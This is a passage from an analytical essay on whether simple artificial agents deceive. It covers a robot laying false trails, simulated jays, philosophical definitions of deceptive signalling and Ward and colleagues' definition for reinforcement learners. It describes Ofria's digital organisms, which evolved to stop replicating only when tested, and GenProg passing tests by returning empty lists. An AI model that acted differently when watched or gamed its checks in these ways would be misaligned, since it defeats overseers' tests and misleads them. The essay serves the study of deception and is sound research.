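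The "deceivers" in this model have no beliefs about anyone. Deception is a fixed strategy with a penalty that represents mental effort, so the results show when deception is advantageous, but not what theory of mind contributes to it. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) gives evolving agents different levels of theory of mind and reports a cycle in which investigators have to be one level above deceivers to dominate them. In Alon and colleagues' game, by contrast, the gains levelled off quickly, perhaps because a seller can disregard the buyer's choice, while an investigator has to work out who is deceiving.

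### A robot that lays false trails

Wagner and Arkin (2011), in *Acting Deceptively*, gave a hiding robot a model of the robot looking for it. The hider chooses one of three corridors, and the seeker can search only one. Before deceiving, the hider checks that its own outcome depends enough on the seeker's choice and that their interests conflict. It then chooses what the seeker should believe and predicts the effect of each false signal it can send. In one example, the hider calculates that heat, sound and tracks all pointing to the right-hand corridor would make the seeker 93% sure the hider was there.

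In simulation, seekers had any combination of infrared, hearing and vision, or no sensors. The hider could first ask up to three questions about the seeker's sensors, which the seeker answered honestly, and could then leave a false heat signature, sound or set of tracks. The hider escaped 78% of the time without asking anything and 95% after three questions.

The design largely guarantees this improvement. If the hider leaves one type of signal without knowing the seeker's sensors, half of the seekers can perceive it. If those seekers all follow it and the others search at random, the hider escapes 83% of the time. A hider that knows the seeker's sensors can be found only by the eighth of seekers without sensors, and they find it a third of the time, so it escapes 96% of the time. The experiment shows the benefit of tailoring a signal to its receiver, but a lookup table from sensors to signals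 would have worked just as well. Wagner and Arkin's margins of error of 3 to 5 percentage points suggest more than 200 runs per setting, although they mention only 30.

In a test with physical robots, the hider knocked over coloured markers on its way to a hiding place. Before that, it had driven to each place ten times to learn which markers it tended to hit. To deceive the seeker, it drove as if towards one place, knocked over the markers on that route and then turned off towards another.

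The hider escaped in 15 of 20 trials. By itself, this is weak evidence that the deception worked, because a seeker searching at random would miss the hider in about 13. But all five failures came in the seven trials where the hider left the wrong pattern of markers. The hider escaped in all 13 trials where the pattern was right, which would happen only about 0.5% of the time if the seeker were guessing.

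The hider assumed that the seeker would interpret the markers the same way it did. But the seeker had learned from its own ten drives to each place, and it knocked over the red marker on only half of its drives to the centre, while the hider did so every time. The hider therefore succeeded with only a rough model of the seeker, partly because the two robots were the same type and had learned the same task.

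### Birds that hide their food again

Western scrub jays bury food, and other jays steal it. A jay that was watched while burying food often moves it later, when it is alone. In *Corvid Re-Caching without 'Theory of Mind'*, van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012) simulated a bird that does the same without representing anyone's knowledge, although the behaviour looks like reasoning about what the onlooker knows.

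The virtual bird remembers where it has hidden food and where it has looked for it. An onlooker causes it stress, which makes it immediately move some of the food to new hiding places. Hours later, it remembers hiding food in places that are now empty, and searching them causes more stress. When more than 60% of its remembered searches in a tray have failed, with each search weighted by the strength of the memory, it moves the food it finds there, though by then it has no record of whether anyone watched.

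Van der Vaart and colleagues simulated two experiments that had been done with real jays. Like those jays, the virtual birds moved more food if they had been watched while hiding it than if they had been alone, and more if the onlooker was dominant than if it was subordinate. They also moved a larger share of the food from the tray that had been closer to the onlooker. They had put less food in that tray, so they more often failed to find food there and became more stressed.

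These results partly reflect the designers' choices. They gave the virtual birds a preference for hiding food far from others, as if the birds had learned this earlier, and tuned it so that about a quarter of the food went into the nearer tray, as with the real jays. They also made dominant onlookers more stressful. But they did not program the later pattern of moving food, which followed from stress and mistaken memories. The birds moved more food in the nearer tray because they failed more often there, not because they remembered that the food was at risk.

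Real jays also seem to remember which onlooker saw which hiding place, and the model would need another rule to reproduce this. Van der Vaart and colleagues suggest that seeing an onlooker again might revive the stress the bird felt earlier. Their explanation is appealing because one mechanism accounts for several patterns, and it would lose much of that appeal if they had to add a rule for each new finding.

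Other simulations show that matching the birds' behaviour proves little. Spaans (2011), in *A spatial agent-based model of corvid caching behavior*, tried to explain the behaviour by the birds' surroundings and the influence of other birds' behaviour, but could not convincingly reproduce all the patterns. Van Dalen (2015), in *Corvid Re-Caching with Theory of Mind*, gave virtual birds the ability to simulate other birds' minds, and they also behaved like the real ones.

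New predictions can distinguish the models. Van der Vaart and colleagues predict, for instance, that a jay will move more food if an experimenter has secretly removed some of it, even if no other bird was watching. A bird that moves food only to protect it from onlookers would have no reason to do this, unless it blamed a thief for the loss.

### What selection and training can supply

Selection can match a signal to a receiver even if the sender has no model of that receiver. Wagner and Arkin similarly say that camouflage relies on tacit knowledge of what predators can perceive. The connection from a Lausanne robot's food sensor to its light likewise works because other robots approach blue light. Whether such cases count as deception is a separate question.

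The difference should appear when receivers respond differently to light. Among robots that avoid blue light, a robot evolved to go dark at food would still go dark, at least for some generations. A robot that could predict its competitors' responses, and knew they avoided blue light, could glow at the food to drive them away.

An agent can deceive someone in a single encounter without theory of mind. The level-1 buyer can work out its bluff without having met a seller before, but an agent trained on thousands of simulated sellers could also bluff successfully on first meeting a real one. Fatemi and colleagues' path planners similarly carried their training over to new maps. An agent can also tailor a signal to a particular receiver without theory of mind, if it has had enough practice or feedback. Cao and colleagues' agent adapted to one observer over hundreds of trips, with the help of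 that observer's predictions. A model of the receiver seems most useful when an agent has only one chance to deceive an unfamiliar type of receiver and knows something about how that receiver reasons.

*A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* makes the stronger claim that successful lying requires theory of mind. It defines a lie as a statement the speaker believes to be false and intends someone else to believe. This definition comes close to making the claim true by definition, and it excludes most of the agents described here. The paper also cites studies in which children who lied better did better on theory-of-mind tasks, but both abilities could improve with general mental development. Alon and colleagues mention more direct evidence, a study in which teaching children theory-of-mind skills led them to deceive constantly.

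None of these simulations takes an agent that models its receiver and one trained on the same task without such a model, and tests both on unfamiliar receivers. Alon and colleagues' level −1 buyer is not a fair substitute for the trained agent, because it ignores how its choice affects later prices and cannot learn from experience. Wagner and Arkin left out a control algorithm, arguing that beating a weak one would prove little. The virtual birds with and without theory of mind come closest, but their designers compared them with known results, not with each other in a new situation.

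The buyer–seller game would suit such a comparison. Researchers could train an ordinary reinforcement learner against level-0 sellers over a limited range of distances, then test it and the level-1 buyer at other distances. They could also switch to sellers that follow a different pricing rule and give both buyers the new rule. If the level-1 buyer adapted at once and the trained one needed many more games, that would be good evidence that an explicit model helps. Without being given the new rule, the level-1 buyer might do just as badly as the trained one, because it would still be planning around the old rule.

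## Can there be deception without any representation of a mind?

The Lausanne robots' controller had 33 connections, none of which represented what another robot knew. Philosophers have traditionally defined deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. The robots cannot deceive in this sense because they have no intentions about anyone's beliefs. Many biologists and some philosophers instead define deception by its function. They count a signal as deceptive if it misleads the receiver and persists because the sender benefits.

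Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, give two reasons for loosening the traditional definition of deception. A big bet at poker can make an opponent fold by making a strong hand seem more likely, without convincing him of anything. And many insects' appearance misleads predators, although the insects presumably don't intend to affect what predators believe.

### An accurate signal that raises a wrong probability

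The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed an influential formal account of deception in his 2010 book *Signals*. In this account, a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state of the world or raises the probability of any other state. Misinformation becomes deception if senders produce it systematically and it benefits them and harms the receiver. Skyrms measures both the benefit and the harm against what each side would get if the receiver knew the truth.

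The probabilities here are frequencies, not beliefs. If 70% of blue lights are near food, the probability of food given a blue light is 70%, even if the receiver cannot represent probabilities. The account can therefore cover robots, and Skyrms applies it to bacteria.

Fallis and Lewis illustrate the account with one of Skyrms's own games. They imagine a species in which females of three equally common types signal to males, and the males choose where to mate. The table lists the female's payoff first.

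| Female | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

If terrestrial and amphibious females send the same signal and aquatic females send a different one, a male who receives the shared signal does best to choose the beach. His payoff there is 8, compared with an average of 5 for either land or water.

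If the female is amphibious, the signal raises the probability that she is terrestrial from 1/3 to 1/2. She gets 10 and the male gets 8, whereas she would have got 2 and he would have got 10 if he had known her type. On Skyrms's account, she has deceived him. Yet the signal is accurate, since only terrestrial and amphibious females send it. It also helps the male, who averages 8.7 per encounter with these signals and 6.7 without any.

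Fallis and Lewis argue that a signal can raise the probability of a false state without being misinformation. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and you turn over the third cup and find nothing. The probability for each of the other cups rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is empty, so its probability has moved in the wrong direction, but you have still learned that the ball isn't under the third cup.

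Skyrms's rule also gives odd results when evidence arrives in steps. Suppose the first of three equally likely states is the actual one. One piece of evidence changes the probabilities to 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, and a second then changes them to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Each step raises the probability of a false state, so Skyrms would count both as misinformation. But together they raise the probability of the true state and lower that of both false ones.

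Fallis and Lewis propose counting a signal as misleading only if it makes the probabilities less accurate overall. One common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between each probability and the truth. When the female is amphibious, the shared signal lowers the score from 0.67 to 0.50, so the male is better informed. This revision seems right, because the female has concealed her exact type without pointing the male towards anything false. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) likewise treats this kind of case as strategic withholding of information.

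The repair also undermines Skyrms's reply to Immanuel Kant, who claimed that universal deception is impossible. Skyrms had offered a version of this game in which the population is at equilibrium even though every signal is deceptive on his account. But each of those signals only rules out a false state.

### A firefly that misleads nobody

Fallis and Lewis's repair has the awkward consequence that a predator's imitation of a mating signal can count as not misleading. Female *Photuris* fireflies copy the mating flash of *Photinus* females and eat the males that respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a place has no female 90% of the time, a mate 8% of the time and a predator 2% of the time, and that both kinds of female always flash. After a flash, the probability of a mate is 80% and that of a predator is 20%. If the flash came from a predator, it raised the probability of the truth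 from 2% to 20%, so under the repair it was not misleading.

Fallis and Lewis accept this conclusion and call the predator sneaky rather than deceptive. They grant that the flash was misleading when the mimicry first appeared, because the established pattern of flashes did not yet include predators.

The working definition used for the robots gives a different answer because it requires the receiver to respond as if something untrue were the case. Flying towards a flash is appropriate if a mate produced it but not if a predator did. Going to the beach, by contrast, works fairly well with either type of female that sends the shared signal. In a simple agent, the response is also easier to observe than any change in the agent's information.

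### When the benefit is an accident

A misleading signal can also be a mistake that happens to benefit the sender. In another of Fallis and Lewis's games, a false signal brings the sender 4, whereas it would get 0 if the receiver knew the truth, so Skyrms counts the signal as beneficial. But a different signal, which misleads nobody, would bring the sender 12. Because 4 is below the sender's average of 4.5 in that situation, selection would make the false signal rarer, so the benefit doesn't explain why the sender uses it. *AI Deception* makes a related distinction for language models by excluding hallucinations, which are false or unfaithful outputs that gain the model nothing through the receiver's response.

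Fallis and Lewis give two examples of signals they do count as deceptive. In the more convincing one, senders have only two signals for three states. A sender in the second state gets a payoff of 2 if it uses the signal shared by the second and third states, but 5 if it uses the signal for the first. Using the first state's signal reduces the receiver's payoff from 2 to 0, and selection makes this more common. Skyrms's account fails to count the signal as deceptive, because the sender would get 10 if the receiver knew the true state.

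Their other example is a variation on the mating game. Terrestrial and amphibious females now each have their own signal, but use the other type's signal 2/9 of the time. An amphibious female that sends the terrestrial signal lowers the probability of her true type from 1/3 to 2/9. But the male goes to the beach after either signal, just as he did when the two types shared one, so every encounter has the same outcome under both systems. If the receiver has responses but no beliefs, it is hard to see what makes one system deceptive and the other honest.

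Other philosophers have tried to define deception without this measure of accuracy. Gregory McWhirter proposed in 2016 that a sender deceives when it misuses a signal, by using it differently from the rest of the population in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. This fits a bird that gives a false alarm among honest callers. But on this view, deception disappears once everyone does it. Fallis and Lewis object that a whole population can send misleading signals, and that an unusual use of a signal can be informative.

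Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, suggested asking whether a use of a signal would undermine communication if it became more common. This test works well for the Lausanne robots, whose attraction to blue light weakened as more of them stopped emitting it near the food. It works less well for the borrowed signal, because receivers still do best by responding in the same way even when every sender in the second state borrows it.

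### Misleading as a function

Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, drop the requirement that the sender benefits. They define a trait's function as the effect that explains why selection kept it. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. On their account, a trait is deceptive if its function is to misinform another organism or keep it from acquiring some information, and the trait succeeds in doing so.

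This definition separates deception from error. A monkey that mistakes a shadow for a predator and calls has misinformed the others, but alarm calls did not evolve because they misinform. It also covers traits that may not be signals, such as the egg-like structures on passionflowers, which deter butterflies from laying eggs there.

Artiga and Paternotte argue that a deceiver need not benefit, since people sometimes tell lies that help others but harm themselves. They have found no animal example and rely on imaginary ones, such as a monkey that warns its relatives about a new predator with the call for a different one. Their disagreement with Fallis and Lewis matters little for evolved robots, because selection keeps a misleading behaviour only if it helps copies of the genes that produce it, and Fallis and Lewis already count a benefit to the sender's genes.

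More importantly, Artiga and Paternotte leave open what misinformation is. Under Skyrms's definition, the amphibious female's accurate signal may again count as deceptive. Their account is more useful for explaining why a misleading behaviour is no accident than for determining whether it is misleading.

*Deception and Self-Deception* (2025) was originally going to defend the view of *deception as a kind of manipulation*, but arguments by Fallis and by Artiga and Paternotte persuaded its author to adopt the functional approach instead. *Deception as mimicry* responds to objections to that approach from Birch and from Fallis and Lewis, and argues that game theory has led philosophers to concentrate too much on signals.

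### What could a robot's light mean?

A signal can be false only if it has content. Birch's *Propositional content in signalling systems* shows that signals can't be false on Skyrms's account. Skyrms takes a signal to mean that the world is in one of the states the signal doesn't rule out, and a signal rules out a state only if it never occurs in that state. So whenever a signal occurs, its content is true. If a vervet monkey sometimes gives its leopard call on seeing a cheetah, then on this account the call means "leopard or cheetah".

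Birch's solution is to define a signal's content as the information it would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, where every state has its own signal. The leopard call could then be false when the monkey has seen a cheetah.

Shea and colleagues distinguish two kinds of content. Informational content is the probabilities of the different states given the signal. Functional content consists of the states that help keep senders and receivers using the signal as they do. They count a state as part of the functional content if the sender uses the signal in that state and both sides do better than they would if the receiver made its best choice without any signals.

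In the mating game, the baseline payoffs are 4 for the female and 6.7 for the male. The shared signal raises these to 10 and 8 whether she is terrestrial or amphibious, so its functional content is "terrestrial or amphibious", which is true. In the firefly case, both sides gain only when the flash comes from a mate, so its content is "mate" and a predator's flash is false. Both results match intuition.

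Among cloned robots selected by group, senders and receivers both gained from the light, so it had functional content, and a clone that glowed in the wrong place would have signalled something false. Unrelated robots lost by glowing at the food. Sender and receiver did not clearly both gain from the light in any state, so it probably had no functional content. Birch's account faces a similar problem, because these robots seem to have had no separating equilibrium nearby. So the robots with the most to gain from a false signal may, surprisingly, have had only a cue to exploit rather than an established meaning.

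### Programs that stopped replicating when tested

A case with no mind on either side comes from Charles Ofria's work on digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, recounts it. Programs that performed certain tasks ran faster, and so replicated faster.

Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand high mutation rates, separately from the advantage of performing tasks, so he tried to block every mutation that made a program replicate faster. Each time a program mutated, the system paused to measure how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and left the rest in the population.

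Replication rates remained constant at first, as Ofria expected, but then rose. He eventually discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. The programs therefore appeared not to replicate during the test, but they replicated faster than their ancestors in the main population.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random distribution of inputs as the main one. This helped, but replication rates kept rising, because programs now performed the tasks only some of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could benefit from the task later. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any program that would have out-replicated its ancestors.

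The first trick depended on particular inputs, as a Lausanne robot's light depended on its food sensor. In the second, a program followed the same random rule inside and outside the test. The test accurately recorded what the program did on one occasion, but the result was misleading because one occasion is a poor sample of random behaviour.

Performing a task only half the time presumably made a program slower, so the test is the most likely reason the randomness evolved. Ofria could have checked this by switching off the test and seeing whether the programs went back to performing tasks every time.

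Scoring well in an unintended way is not always deceptive. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also describes virtual creatures that Karl Sims selected for their average speed over ten simulated seconds. They grew tall and fell over instead of learning to walk. The program measured their speed correctly, even though this measure didn't reward what Sims wanted.

GenProg, a program-repair algorithm, is a harder case. It "fixed" a faulty sorting program by making it always return an empty list, which passed because the tests checked only that nothing was out of order. A functional definition can't classify the case until someone decides whether a pass is supposed to indicate that the program can sort, which was false, or only that nothing is out of order, which was true.

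### Applying the definitions

The table applies the main definitions to two behaviours of the unrelated Lausanne robots and to the first trick that Ofria's programs evolved.

| Requirement for deception | Going dark at food | Glowing elsewhere | Halting in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intention to cause a false belief | No | No | No |
| A probability moves the wrong way, and the sender benefits | Yes, while light is a cue to food | Probably, even if accidental | Yes, while halting still suggests a slow program |
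| Probabilities become less accurate, and the benefit explains this | Yes, while light is a cue to food | Not shown | Yes, while halting still suggests a slow program |
| Use differs from the rest of the population's | Only while most robots glow at food | Unclear | Only while most programs replicate in the test |
| The function is to misinform or withhold information | Yes | Not shown | Yes |

The robots' light away from food fails most of the tests because nobody has shown that selection kept it for misleading others.

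Going dark at food raises the question of whether silence can deceive. Fallis and Lewis report that most philosophers distinguish deceiving people from keeping them in the dark, while Artiga and Paternotte count both as deception. The distinction is not sharp, because receivers can respond to the absence of a signal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that blue light appears at 80% of food sources and 20% of poison sources. If the two are equally common, a source without blue light has only a 20% chance of being food. A robot that goes dark at food therefore lowers the probability of the true state, food, from 50% to 20%, which is misleading even by Fallis and Lewis's standard.

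If food and poison were lit equally often, darkness would leave the probability of food at 50%. Going dark would then withhold information without misleading other robots. The same behaviour can therefore start as deception and become mere concealment as it spreads. In the Lausanne experiment, light remained a weak cue to the food for hundreds of generations, so darkness was probably still slightly misleading.

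### Receivers without beliefs

Ofria's test system compared two numbers and deleted some programs. It had no beliefs in any ordinary sense, but it kept fast programs that it was supposed to delete. One can reasonably say that the programs deceived it, because its response would have been correct for slow programs. The test's purpose determines which responses are correct, as selection for foraging does for the robots.

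This standard also works better than accuracy when a receiver can't adapt. Once every program halted in the test, halting would no longer have predicted anything about a program's replication rate, so it would have stopped being misleading on Fallis and Lewis's measure. But the test would still have let fast programs through.

Ofria had beliefs, and the rising replication rates surprised him, but he wasn't the receiver in the relevant sense. Selection favoured programs for passing the test, and his confusion didn't affect which ones survived.

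### The individual and its lineage

A program halted in Ofria's test because its ancestors had survived by halting, not because it had learned how to pass. Similarly, an individual robot stops emitting light near food, but the history of its lineage explains why. If a deceiver must both act and choose its actions for their effects, neither the robot nor its lineage qualifies, since the robot doesn't choose and the lineage doesn't act. Functional accounts avoid the problem by treating the individual as the sender and using the lineage only to explain its behaviour.

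The gap is narrower in reinforcement learning, where the network that sends a misleading signal is also the one that training adjusts. *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, a 2023 paper by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, proposed a definition of deception that keeps the traditional requirement of intention but can apply to such agents. The definition uses causal games, mathematical models of how agents' decisions affect outcomes and one another's payoffs. Under this definition, one agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something that is false and that the deceiver doesn't believe.

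Ward and colleagues define belief and intention in terms of behaviour. Roughly, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would after observing that the proposition was true, and would act differently after observing that the proposition was false. It intends an effect if the effect is part of its reason for choosing one policy over another. The test is whether the other policy would have been just as good if the effect had been guaranteed either way.

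In the invented foraging example, a robot that finds food gets 10 units if it stays dark and 8 if its glow attracts a competitor. If the competitor were certain to stay away, glowing would also bring 10. Keeping the competitor away is therefore the reason for staying dark. The competitor acts as it would if it had observed that there was no food there, while the finder stays and eats.

A reinforcement learner that behaved like this would meet the definition, even if it did not represent the competitor's mind. Ward and colleagues count reinforcement learners among the agents that can deceive. An evolved robot arguably meets the definition too, if one treats its fitness score as its payoff. The main doubt is whether the robot has its own reason for turning off its light, since selection among its ancestors fixed its policy before it was built.

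### What the choice of definition changes

Defining deception to require an intention in the ordinary sense captures a difference in what an agent is likely to do next. Someone who wants you to believe something false will try another method if the first one fails. An evolved robot would probably just keep switching off its light near the food. Calling both deceivers encourages people to expect a flexibility that the robot lacks, as the headlines about lying robots did. It can also suggest blame, which makes no sense for a controller with 33 connections.

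Defenders of a functional definition reply that selection can supply the flexibility. When Ofria closed one loophole, the population evolved another way to pass the test, although no program was trying to pass it. An experimenter who had dismissed the first trick because the programs had no intentions would have been unprepared for the second. Artiga and Paternotte add that it is often hard to tell whether a monkey intends to mislead, so a definition that covers both possibilities lets researchers study the behaviour before they settle that question.

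For simple artificial agents, the functional definition is more useful, as long as researchers say separately whether an agent models its receivers. To show that a behaviour's function is to mislead, an experimenter can remove the receivers' ability to respond and see whether selection or training still maintains the behaviour. To show that an agent has something closer to an intention, the experimenter has to change how receivers respond and see whether the agent adjusts its behaviour without further selection or training.
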